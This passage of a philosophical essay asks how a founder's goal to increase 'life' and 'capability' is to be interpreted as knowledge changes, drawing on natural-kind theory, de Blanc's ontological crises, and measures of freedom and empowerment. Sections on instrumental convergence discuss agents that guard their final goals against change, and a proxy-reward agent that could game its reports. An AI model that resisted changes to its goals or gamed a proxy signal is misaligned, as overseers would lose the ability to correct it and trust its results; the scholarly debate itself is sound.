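Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, argue that trying to define life now is like trying to define water before molecular theory. Definitions based on metabolism have trouble excluding fire, and those based on thermodynamics have trouble excluding crystals. Many researchers on the origin of life prefer a third definition, that life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. But a mule is alive and can't reproduce. Before Darwinian evolution began, early cells may also have reproduced without copying themselves exactly. Someone who dismisses such cases as unimportant exceptions is relying on criteria that the definition doesn't contain.

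Cleland and Chyba think definitions fail here because a definition only analyses a concept people already have. This works for "bachelor", a category that depends only on human interests. But water is a *natural kind*, meaning that nature determines what belongs to it. Before chemistry, people trying to define water could only argue about which of its observable properties, such as being wet or tasteless, were essential.

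A premature definition can do practical harm. In 1976, the two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for microbes. The head of the biology team later wrote that one experiment's results, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as presumptive evidence of life. But another instrument had found no organic molecules, which strongly influenced scientists to prefer a chemical explanation. That instrument had become a test for life by accident, and it relied on a biochemical definition. Cleland and Chyba report later findings that it would have missed as many as a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil. Its failure to find organic molecules was therefore weaker evidence against life than people took it to be, though this doesn't show that there was life on Mars.

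The founder was therefore probably wise not to define "life" in her deed. Jan Spacek argued that astrobiologists should drop the word if they can't define it. Cleland (2022) replied in *Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* that no one can define any natural kind term, and that such terms are useful in science anyway. A week later, in *Why the term ‘life’ is important to research in astrobiology*, she gave the example of the alchemists, who wrongly thought water was an indivisible element but were still talking about the same substance that chemists now explain.

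All this depends on whether life is a natural kind. Alvarado (2023) points out in *¿Es la vida una clase natural?* that Cleland's case against definitions rests mainly on the assumption that it is. Cleland and Chyba had themselves allowed that life might not be a natural kind, in which case its definition would always be a matter of linguistic choice. A theory of reference can explain what "life" refers to if living things share a nature, but biologists have to find out whether they do.

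### Which kind the founder pointed to

Even if living things share a nature, they share several other things too. Every organism the founder could point to is made of cells, has a carbon-based chemistry, and shares distant ancestors with the others. Suppose an explorer finds something on another planet that feeds, repairs itself and breeds, but is made largely of silicon. It is the same kind of thing as a salmon if organisation is what matters, but not if chemistry or ancestry is, and pointing at the salmon doesn't determine which one matters.

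Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Jutronić (2019) illustrates it with an example in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*. Someone points at a horse and gives it a name. The animal also belongs to other natural kinds, so what makes this a name for horses? If the answer is that the speaker meant horses, the theory relies on the ability to mean one thing rather than another, which is what it was supposed to explain.

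The problem can arise even on Putnam's own account. He held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. He imagined finding "tigers" on Mars that look like ours but have silicon chemistry, and said that whether they are tigers depends on the context. The founder's interests would likewise help determine whether the silicon creature was alive.

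One common reply is to add a little description to the pointing. Someone who points at an animal can say "that animal", which rules out naming its colour or its left side. The founder could similarly say "things organised as these are, whatever they are made of". She would need to be right about the sort of similarity she meant, but she would not need to know how living things are organised.

Defenders of a purely causal theory try to do without any description by proposing that a name attaches to whatever property explains most of the features the speaker noticed. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, its hunting and its size, while being a mammal explains much less, so "cat" refers to cats. This works quite well for cats, but what "life" refers to would depend on what the founder noticed. If she noticed growth and self-repair, the best explanation may be a form of organisation that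 a silicon creature could share. If she noticed under a microscope that all her samples were made of cells with much the same parts, the best explanation would be common descent. In either case, her experience would affect what her word referred to, even if she held no theory.

In *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, Iikawa and Sasaki propose that descriptions fix reference, with relevant future theorists playing a part. This would suit a founder who expects biology to improve, but much then depends on which theorists count as relevant. If two schools of biologists disagreed about silicon creatures and one died out for lack of money, few people would want funding to determine what the deed means.

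*Externalism without Essentialism* raises a more basic objection to Twin Earth. It argues that Putnam's verdict depends on essentialism, the view that a kind has a nature it could not have lacked, and that actual scientific classification makes this view untenable. If so, there may be several equally good ways to group the founder's samples, and science alone would not settle which to use. The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) tests how people use a biological term and finds that both descriptions and causal history help determine its reference. It concludes that no one theory fits all natural kind terms. The founder's trustees therefore can't assume that "life" works like "water" just because both name things in nature.

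### What the founder would say if she knew

The philosopher Frank Jackson defends the older idea that reference depends on descriptions, partly by using Twin Earth. Most readers of the story agree that XYZ isn't water. Jackson takes this as evidence that they were already disposed to apply "water" only to whatever shares the underlying nature of the liquid in their lakes. That disposition amounts to a description, although few people could have stated it beforehand. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), which discusses Jackson, also acknowledges the appeal of the idea that knowing a kind term's meaning takes more than being able to use it to refer to the right kind.

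Putnam's argument about gold unintentionally gives Jackson some support, because it relies on how Archimedes was disposed to use his word. To show that Archimedes would have been wrong about the metal, Putnam asked whether anyone could doubt that Archimedes would have agreed once he had heard about its structure.

Putnam could reply with his example of elms and beeches, which he had no disposition to tell apart. Jackson can say that Putnam was disposed to defer to people who could, and that this is also a description. Kripke instead argued that even when a description fixes what a name refers to, it doesn't give the name's meaning, because people still use the name for the same thing when they talk about situations in which the description would be false of it.

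The dispute has limited importance for the founder, because even under Jackson's account her goal can concern things she has never heard of, provided she would classify them one way or the other once she knew the facts. The two accounts differ when her dispositions don't settle how to classify something. Suppose that, after a full briefing on viruses, she would call them alive on some days and not on others. Her word "alive" would then have no definite application to viruses under Jackson's account, but it may have one under Putnam's, so long as living things share a nature and her interests pick out that nature rather than another.

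### Wanting a thing under a description

Even if we knew what the founder's words refer to, we would still have some doubt about what she wants. Suppose a thirsty traveller from Earth lands on Twin Earth and asks for water. If Putnam is right, there is none, but a glass of XYZ would still satisfy her, because she wanted water as something to drink. A chemist who had come to study H₂O would want that substance itself, so XYZ would be no use to him.

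Putnam's distinction between two theories of "water" helps make this precise. A *possible world* is a complete way things might have been.

- In every possible world, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in *that* world.
- In every possible world, water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass in the *actual* world.

Putnam accepted the second. Wants can take either form. Suppose the founder thinks life is valuable. She might want whatever is valuable, in which case she wants something else if she is mistaken, and would have wanted something else if life had not been valuable. Or she might want life, whether or not it is valuable. Philosophers call the first want *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

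The two wants lead to different actions if she is mistaken about the value of more life. Suppose that adding more life mostly added creatures that were miserable from birth to death, and that this had no value. Trustees who wanted whatever was valuable would stop adding life, while those who wanted life itself would continue.

A setter who distrusts her own understanding might therefore choose "whatever is valuable" as her purpose, so that her mistakes about what is valuable don't become part of it. But trustees given only those words would face Meno's second question, because they wouldn't know which things to pursue. The words also need a definite application. People agreed on which samples were water before chemists discovered what the samples had in common, but they don't agree on which things are valuable to begin with. A setter could defer to an imagined wiser judge, but then the content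 of her goal would depend on how she described the judge.

The founder may also have wanted life under a description, as the sort of thing she loved in forests and salmon. Suppose biologists then discover the nature of life, and find that a film of chemicals on a hot rock has it while a creature that sings and mourns its dead does not. The word "life" in her deed would refer to the film. Yet she might not care about the film at all, and might have given everything she owned for the creature. In that case, the word would have gone beyond her understanding to something she did not want. What the trustees should do after such a discovery is a separate problem about revising goals.

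### How "life" and "capability" differ

Putnam allowed that some natural kind words have no single hidden nature behind them. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ greatly in chemistry but have much the same texture. Some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a common cause, while typical cases of others share only a cluster of symptoms. Putnam held that where there is no hidden structure, or there are too many for any to matter, superficial characteristics determine what the word applies to. If living things are like that, what "life" applies to will depend on the features people already associate with it, and the founder's picture of the world will matter much more.

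The meaning of some words doesn't depend on a hidden nature. A hunter is someone who hunts, and no discovery about the inner structure of hunters could show that somebody who hunts every day isn't one. Putnam called these one-criterion words. "Capability" looks like one, since a creature's capabilities are the things it is able to do. Putnam noticed that one-criterion words tend to acquire a natural-kind sense over time, so a future science of ability might give "capability" such a sense. But it's hard to see what inner structure a salmon's leap and a citizen's vote could share.

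A one-criterion word can apply to things its user never imagined. "Hunter" covers people who hunt animals the user has never heard of, and "capability" covers whatever the octopuses learn to do, whether or not humans have a name for it. But the criterion leaves some cases open, such as whether an oak does anything in the relevant sense, or whether the tapeworm's power to infect a new host should count. Biologists may one day discover a fact that settles whether viruses are alive, but a biologist who knew everything about oaks and tapeworms would still have to ask how the founder meant "capability".

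"Flourishing" is probably somewhere between the two. A botanist can discover much about what makes an oak grow tall and resist disease, and the founder can want the oak to flourish without knowing any of it. But the flourishing of an oak, a heron and a human being may have no structure in common. Even for one species, the facts about growth and health don't by themselves show which conditions are good for the creature. A dog might live two extra years in pain, for example.

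The limit of content is therefore weaker for "life" than for "capability", provided that life is a natural kind and the founder wanted that kind rather than the features she happened to love. If so, she can leave "life" undefined and let biologists work out what she was referring to. Experts can't work out what "capability" refers to in the same way. They can agree on a definition, as doctors did for arthritis, but someone would have to decide what it covers.

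## What becomes of a goal when its setter's picture of the world changes

The founder sorted things into living and not living. Two centuries later, the biologists who advise her trustees use more categories. A virus does little on its own but makes copies of itself inside a cell. A bacterial spore can lie dormant in dry soil for years and then germinate. A simulated worm on a computer in the trust's office crawls towards simulated food. The trustees know far more about all three than the founder did, but they can't tell how much any of them adds to "the extent of life".

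An *ontology* is the set of kinds and states an agent uses to describe the world. The founder's ontology had two kinds, and her goal was about one of them. If "life" names a natural kind, and that kind is what she wanted, biologists may be able to find out what her goal covers. Otherwise the trustees need another way to translate the goal into their own ontology.

Sometimes a better ontology doesn't include the thing the goal was about. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it has worked out what its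 goal now means. He wrote about artificial agents but thought humans go through such crises too.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own observations, because it has the same kinds of observation whatever theory it holds. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejected this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and the signal is only a proxy for those effects. Trustees who promised to maximise the number of favourable reports from surveyors would never have to think about viruses, but they could keep their promise by bribing the surveyors.

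### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc proposed a systematic translation for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on the new state. The old model is O₀, the new one is O₁, and the goal is a utility function U₀ that assigns a number to every state in O₀.

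The translation needs a map φ from the states of O₁ back to those of O₀. A new state may not match any single old state, so φ gives a probability for each old state instead. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U₁(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

Here φ(t | s) is the probability that the map gives to old state *t* when it starts from *s*.

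De Blanc required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

To find such a map, he added a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, and chose the two together so that each model could simulate the other. Suppose the agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, lets the old model predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should also lead to similar observations. The best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

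Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action *x*, and A contains the probability of each observation in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program ran ten searches for a good pair of maps, each from a random starting point. In the best result, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, the new second and fourth squares matched the old second and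 third, and the new middle square was split almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which seems sensible.

But the old fourth square was both the right end of the corridor and three steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor these are different squares. De Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of the right end. Suppose the agent had wanted the fourth square because warm air came through a vent three steps from the left end. The map would now send it to the wrong place, because it doesn't account for why the agent wanted to be there. Pointing at a salmon left the same ambiguity about "life".

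The translation also loses some of what the agent has learnt. By de Blanc's figures, when the new middle square is translated into the old model and back, it comes back as itself only about 28% of the time, less often than as either of its neighbours. His remark that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information is true of the end squares but not of the middle one.

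### A virus worth half a salmon

To apply the method to the trust, we can give living things a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Suppose the founder had a single test, for activity such as growth or movement. In her model, living things always pass and other things never do. Her successors find that viruses pass half the time, depending on whether there are cells nearby to infect.

Consider just the term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ), which compares the observations that the new model predicts with those the old one predicts after translation. An even mixture of "living" and "not living" would also pass half the time, so this is the best match for a virus. Its utility is therefore

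0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

By the same reasoning, a spore that is active in one test out of ten scores 0.1. The simulated worm scores 1 if movement on a screen counts as activity. The full criterion also compares how things change over time, which could alter these scores.

The method preserves the founder's clear judgements, since a salmon still scores 1 and a rock 0, and it lets the trustees compare plans again. But nothing in her deed implies that a thing's value depends on how often it passes a test for activity. She might have valued a dormant spore as highly as a growing bacterium because of what it could become. She might also have thought viruses worthless, which would fit her judgements about salmon and rocks just as well. If the trustees add up the scores, they will prefer three viruses to one salmon, a comparison she never made.

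The 0.5 comes from the poor fit between two ways of classifying things, not from doubt about whether a virus is alive. A trustee could hope to settle such doubt by studying viruses, but the 0.5 could remain even when there was nothing left to learn about them.

The translated goal covers things the founder never imagined, but it can't rate any of them above the best or below the worst of what she had already ranked, because every new utility is an average of old ones. This is a more serious problem for a goal that is meant to reach beyond its setter's understanding. If the trustees discover a kind of creature that she would have valued a thousand times as much as a salmon, it can score at most 1. A creature in constant agony, whose existence she would have thought worse than a rock's, can't score below 0.

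De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and he left it to others to work out what to do when they change. The founder looked at pond water through a magnifying glass and her successors have electron microscopes, so even the observations in the two models would not match.

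*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. Each ontology describes an item by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A *linear ontology translation* is a linear function Ψ that turns the new description of every item into the old one:

Ψ(new description of x) = old description of x, for every x.

If such a function exists, any goal that scores items by a weighted sum of their old features carries over exactly. But the definition requires the old ontology to already describe every item. If the founder's ontology had described viruses, her trustees could have used that description.

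### Whether a final goal can stay fixed

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, criticises what he calls the finality argument. According to this argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by its current goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Totschnig thinks this is wrong about any general reasoner, meaning one that develops an understanding of the whole world, including itself. Such a reasoner's goal depends on its understanding in two ways.

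The first concerns meaning. Totschnig borrows the philosopher Steve Petersen's example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. If the machine has used up all the paper and all the people, is an object of the right shape still a paper clip? A technical specification could postpone such questions but not rule them out for good. The definition of a metre, for instance, refers to light, a vacuum and a second, so it depends on a theory of physics that may turn out to be wrong.

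Totschnig asks what we would do if somebody left us a goal that mentioned phlogiston or vital force. We could read it as its setter did, but then nobody could achieve it. Or we could read it as the setter would have if they had known what we know, but then we would have to guess what they would have wanted. The trustees may have to make the same choice about "living".

This shows that an agent's understanding of its goal can change without the goal changing. When the woman with the sick sister learns that the cure is a diet, she understands her goal better, but it is the same goal. Totschnig replies in effect that the difference doesn't matter in practice, because we can't predict how a learning agent will come to interpret the words we gave it, so we should regard it as setting its own goal. That seems right about the virus if nothing the founder said or wanted settles the case. It seems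 wrong about the cure, because whether something is a cure depends on the sister's health, regardless of what anyone believes.

Totschnig's second argument is that a general reasoner would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it isn't obvious that a final end needs support from anything else. Totschnig could answer that the value of knowledge supports the pursuit of knowledge without being a further goal. Even so, an agent might recognise that its goal had no such support and pursue it anyway.

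In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He adds that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

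### Protecting a goal and interpreting it

Bostrom also defends a version of the finality argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the goal from changing. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrated this with an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it now values. Trustees who want more life likewise have a reason to appoint successors who will want it too.

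Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or delete a part of a complicated goal that it never expects to use. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. Bostrom notes that someone who doesn't particularly like children now may still decide to have a child, expecting to value it for its own sake.

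In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) replied to Totschnig that the finality argument also assumes an agent with a perfect model of the world. A real agent could change its goal by accident, through an action whose effects it failed to predict. The trustees could change their goal this way by funding a school of biology without foreseeing how it would change the meaning of "life".

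Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be instrumentally rational without protecting its goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, so the next day she no longer has the goal and stops. On their view, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. A critic on the forum LessWrong replies that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

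Another comment in the discussion helps explain the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of agent. The first judges the whole future by the goal it has now, and maximises Σₜ V₀(sₜ), where sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. The second judges each moment by the goal it will have then, and maximises Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ). The first has a reason to keep its goal, while the second would do best to give itself a goal that is very easy to achieve. The founder's purpose is of the first kind, since she wanted more life in 2400, not trustees who get whatever they happen to want then. The critic's reply therefore holds for her trustees while they share her purpose.

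None of this answers Totschnig's argument about meaning. Bostrom mentions in a footnote, citing de Blanc, that an agent that changes its ontology might rewrite its goal to fit the new one. He treats this as a change in how the agent represents the goal. But an agent can be determined to keep its goal and still not know which of several goals in its new ontology matches the old one. Suppose one trustee wants to set up a reserve for viruses and another thinks this would betray the founder. Both may be entirely loyal to her purpose, so stronger loyalty would not settle their disagreement.

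Totschnig and Bostrom disagree about motivation. Totschnig expects a general reasoner to give up a goal it finds groundless, while Bostrom sees no reason why it must. Bostrom seems to be right, at least about agents that are only good at planning. Totschnig has the stronger argument about what a goal means in cases the old goal left open. Protecting a goal too strictly can also do damage. If the trustees kept forever to the founder's list of living things, they would preserve her ignorance along with her purpose, as the leper hospitals did for their founders.

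### Whether some ignorance is permanent

Better science might eventually remove most of these difficulties. The physicist David Deutsch gives a general reason to hope so in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can. Deutsch thinks that humans can similarly create any explanation that another mind can. If we are slower or remember less, machines can make up the difference. He considers the claim that some phenomena would still be beyond us no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

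In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that some things are probably beyond human understanding. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp much that rats can't, and he saw no reason to think humans are free of such limits. His main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We can't find it by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, or by examining the brain, because perception shows us only things in space. McGinn also thought that inferring causes from what we perceive would only lead us to more physical concepts.

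McGinn did not think this property was supernatural, and he allowed that a different kind of mind might understand it easily. Deutsch's charge therefore doesn't refute him unless human beings are universal explainers, and the comparison with computers doesn't prove that they are. A clerk with enough paper could carry out every step of a program that proves a theorem without knowing why the theorem was true. But McGinn's last step is also doubtful, because physicists have introduced concepts, such as the quantum state, that are very unlike anything people perceive, and he can't be sure that no such concept will ever explain consciousness.

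Suppose the founder valued life partly because some living things have experiences. Then whether the simulated worm matters depends partly on whether it has experiences. If Deutsch is right, someone could eventually find out which systems have experiences and why. He thinks moral knowledge can grow in the same way, so on his view people could also discover whether the founder was right to care about experience. If McGinn is right, human trustees may never know why a brain produces experience, and so may never have a well-founded test for whether the worm has any. Her goal could still depend on whether it does, even if the trustees could never tell.

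The trustees can't tell which of these situations they are in, because an unanswerable question looks the same to them as one that nobody has answered yet. Deutsch's argument also gives no date for an answer, and the trustees may have to decide this year whether to pay for a million simulated worms. If they do pay, they should at least not drain the last marsh on the estate to make room for the computers, since later trustees could switch off the computers but might not be able to restore the marsh.

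## How to tell whether capability has increased

Suppose the trustees have agreed on which things are alive. The fish ladder seems to have increased capability, because salmon that used to stop below the weir can now go upstream. A village school that the trust supports has replaced its fiddle lessons with bookkeeping. To judge whether that change increased capability, someone has to compare being able to play the fiddle with being able to keep accounts, and the founder left no scale for that.

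A measure of capability that didn't depend on the values of whoever was measuring would let her trustees check their progress without relying on her judgement or their own. Economists and researchers on artificial agents have both proposed measures that seem to come close.

### Counting options

Economists usually start with an *option set*, the alternatives an agent can choose from. *Freedom* (Ryan, 2012) gives the standard framework, in which X is a finite set of all the options under discussion and A ≽ B means that option set A provides at least as much freedom of opportunity as option set B. Ryan takes X as given, so somebody must divide the world into options before the theory can be applied.

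Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, so {x} ~ {y}.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

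Each axiom seems harmless, but together they imply that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive".

An example with {fiddle, Greek} and {bookkeeping, welding} shows why. A pupil who can study only the fiddle has as much freedom as one who can study only bookkeeping. By independence, adding Greek to both sets keeps them equal, so {fiddle, Greek} ranks equally with {bookkeeping, Greek}. Similarly, {Greek} ranks equally with {welding}, and adding bookkeeping to both makes {bookkeeping, Greek} rank equally with {bookkeeping, welding}. If the ranking is transitive, the original two sets therefore rank equally. Similar swaps show that any two sets of the same size do too. Strict monotonicity ranks {fiddle, Greek} above {fiddle}, and independence lets us add the same further options to both,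 so one more option always means more freedom.

If the trustees accept the axioms, they have to conclude from the school report that capability has not changed, since the pupils have lost one subject and gained one. If they think it has changed, they have to reject an axiom.

### Duplicate options and bad ones

According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), Pattanaik and Xu gave an example against their own principle, which measures freedom by counting options. Someone who can travel in a blue car is offered a red one as well. By this measure, the person's freedom increases as much as it would have if the offer had been a train.

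The problem comes from the independence axiom. A set containing only a train offers as much freedom as a set containing only a blue car, since neither offers a choice. If a red car is added to both, independence implies that they still offer equal freedom. But somebody with a train and a car surely has more choice than somebody with two cars that differ in colour, because how much an option adds depends on what is already there.

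In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu responded by adding a measure of how similar options are, defined independently of the agent's preferences. This works for the cars if everyone agrees that they are similar. A courier would agree, but an undertaker who needs a car for a funeral might not. If the agent's preferences are left out, someone else has to decide which differences matter.

Sen raised a different objection, that a person choosing among three options she considers bad does not seem to have as much freedom as a person choosing among three she considers good. If a tenant can pick any of three flooded cellars and her neighbour can pick any of three dry flats, counting options gives them equal freedom. The objection applies mainly to the axiom of indifference between no-choice situations, because that axiom ignores the quality of options.

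Defenders of counting options can answer that they are measuring freedom, not welfare. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) illustrates the difference with two options, x and y, where x is better. Someone who cares only about the outcome and will choose it herself should be indifferent between {x} and {x, y}, because she would pick x from either. If a random device will choose for her, she may well prefer {x}. If the sets are ranked only by freedom, {x, y} comes first, and {x} and {y} tie even though x is better. Each of the six possible rankings of this kind suits some purpose.

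*Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) gives evidence that people use the word "freedom" as these defenders do, by counting options. A large majority of participants ranked option sets by size when judging freedom, but used a variety of rules when judging welfare. The results hardly varied between countries. This gives the founder no reason to make freedom in that sense her final end, since trustees would serve it by flooding three more cellars and offering them for rent.

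### Weights

A natural fix is to give some options more weight than others. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy about several people sharing a limited stock of options. If a set always offers more freedom than any smaller set within it, and reallocating options among them can't increase everyone's freedom, then each option can be given a numerical weight such that the set with the larger total offers more freedom.

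Such weights can answer Sen's objection, because a dry flat can weigh more than a flooded cellar. But they can't solve the problem with the cars, because a red car adds the same amount whether or not there is already a blue one.

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoided this in their work on diversity by weighting attributes. If λₖ is the weight of attribute *k*, the value of a set is

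V(A) = Σ λₖ, summed over every attribute that at least one option in A has.

Suppose that being a car has a weight of 4, being a train 3, and being red or blue 0.1 each. A blue car is worth 4.1. Adding a red car raises the total only to 4.2, because the set already includes a car. Adding a train instead raises it to 7.1.

This handles both objections if the weights are right. If every option has one attribute that no other option shares, and every attribute weighs 1, the formula counts options. So counting involves weights too, and whoever counts treats all options as equally important and equally different from one another.

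If the founder sets the weights on different attributes, the measure of capability depends on which attributes she has thought of and how much she cares about each. The trustees may know more, but then their values replace hers. The agents themselves seem better placed, but pupils disagree about the value of fiddles, and no one knows how to find out what a salmon would choose.

Nehring and Puppe also showed how to work backwards from a ranking of sets to preferences, as Barberà and colleagues describe. They assumed that a set never offers less freedom than any set it contains, and that an option which adds freedom to a set also adds freedom to every smaller set within it. Using David Kreps's theorem about the desire for flexibility, they showed that such a ranking behaves as if it came from a collection of preference orderings. New options add nothing to a set exactly when, in every ordering,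 the set already has something at least as good as each of them. For example, a second car adds nothing if no ordering ranks it above the first.

The weights are still needed, because the theorem starts from somebody's ranking of option sets and derives preferences that would explain it. More than one collection of preferences may fit the ranking, and if the trustees ranked the sets, the preferences reflect the trustees' judgement.

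### Whether to write a list

Nussbaum and Sen faced a more practical form of the same choice in their work on the capability approach. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play, and being able to live with concern for animals and plants. She thought a just society owes every citizen at least a threshold level of each, and she regarded the list as open to revision. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list drawn up by theorists. He thought which capabilities matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and that the people concerned should select and weight them through public discussion.

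People can see the values in a list and criticise them. If the founder had attached Nussbaum's list to her deed, her trustees would have found it harder to drop whatever was inconvenient. But the list mostly reflects what matters in a human life, so it would do little for an octopus whose new abilities have no human name. Sen's approach would let people in 2400 correct the founder's mistakes, but the octopus still couldn't take part.

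Nussbaum's list also doesn't produce a total. She held that more of one central capability can't make up for a shortage of another, so a society that gained in play and lost in health would have no overall score. This is probably a strength in a theory of what citizens are owed. But the founder asked for more capability, so she would need some way to combine the items.

### Amounts, permissions and rivals

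Measuring a single ability can also require a choice. Many abilities come in degrees, so there are infinitely many options to count. The economist Yongsheng Xu proposed instead measuring the volume of the set of things a person can achieve. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) discusses this approach and notes that a condition that treats all the dimensions alike may be too restrictive when people consider some more important than others.

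Volume also depends on the scale along each dimension. If one animal hears sounds from 20 to 60 kilohertz and another from 0.1 to 10, the first has the wider range in kilohertz, 40 against 9.9. A musician would count octaves, which are doublings of frequency, and by that measure the first animal hears about 1.6 and the second about 6.6. Both scales describe the animals accurately.

Another choice arises when some options are possible but forbidden. Barberà and colleagues describe three rules by Martin van Hees for measuring freedom from human interference. The first counts the permitted options, the second counts the forbidden ones and ranks a situation higher if it has fewer, and the third takes permitted options as a share of all technically possible ones. Suppose a village can do 10 things and the law permits 8. New inventions raise the number to 20, of which the law permits 12. Permitted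 options have risen from 8 to 12, forbidden options have risen from 2 to 8, and the permitted share has fallen from 80% to 60%. The village is therefore freer under the first rule and less free under the other two.

An agent's options can also depend on what others do. The economist Kaushik Basu pointed this out for markets, where a buyer who changes her order may change the prices and then be unable to afford what she wanted. The fish ladder has the same problem if it is narrow. Each salmon below the weir can climb it only if most of the others don't try, so adding up what each fish could do alone would exaggerate what the ladder has done for all of them. When Barberà and colleagues wrote, they knew of no published work that settled how to define option sets in such cases.

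### Influence in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into future states. It requires neither a list nor weights. They treat the world as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by acting and an observer tries to read it from the resulting states.

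The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S′ is how much, on average, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment uses whichever pattern of action gives the largest value, a quantity engineers call *channel capacity*:

𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is the probability of each action. A salmon below a weir with no ladder ends up below the weir whatever it does, so it has 0 bits of empowerment in this respect. With a reliable ladder it can end up above or below, which gives it 1 bit. If the ladder carries a climbing fish to the top only half the time, the fish's empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits, because an observer who finds it below the weir can't tell whether it tried to climb.

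The definition of empowerment doesn't include a goal. If an octopus develops an ability that humans have no name for, its empowerment can rise as long as somebody's model of the world includes the states the ability affects. Empowerment comes about as close as any measure to what the founder hoped for.

### The chance of reaching a goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, objected that empowerment has no clear interpretation as the ability to attain goals. They wanted an artificial agent that would preserve people's power without needing to know what each person actually wanted. Their alternative, *goal-attainment power*, starts with a list of goals the person might have. For each goal *g*, C_g is the chance that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

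I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, summed over all the possible goals, with ζ > 1.

They derived this formula from axioms in four steps.

- *Neutrality* requires the score to depend only on how many goals have each chance, not on which goals they are. The score must also rise continuously with every chance. A goal whose chance is the same in two situations must not affect which of them scores higher, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. These conditions imply that the score has the form F(Σ f(C_g)), where F and f are increasing functions.
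- *Reliability preference* requires the score to rise when some chance moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This makes f curve upwards.
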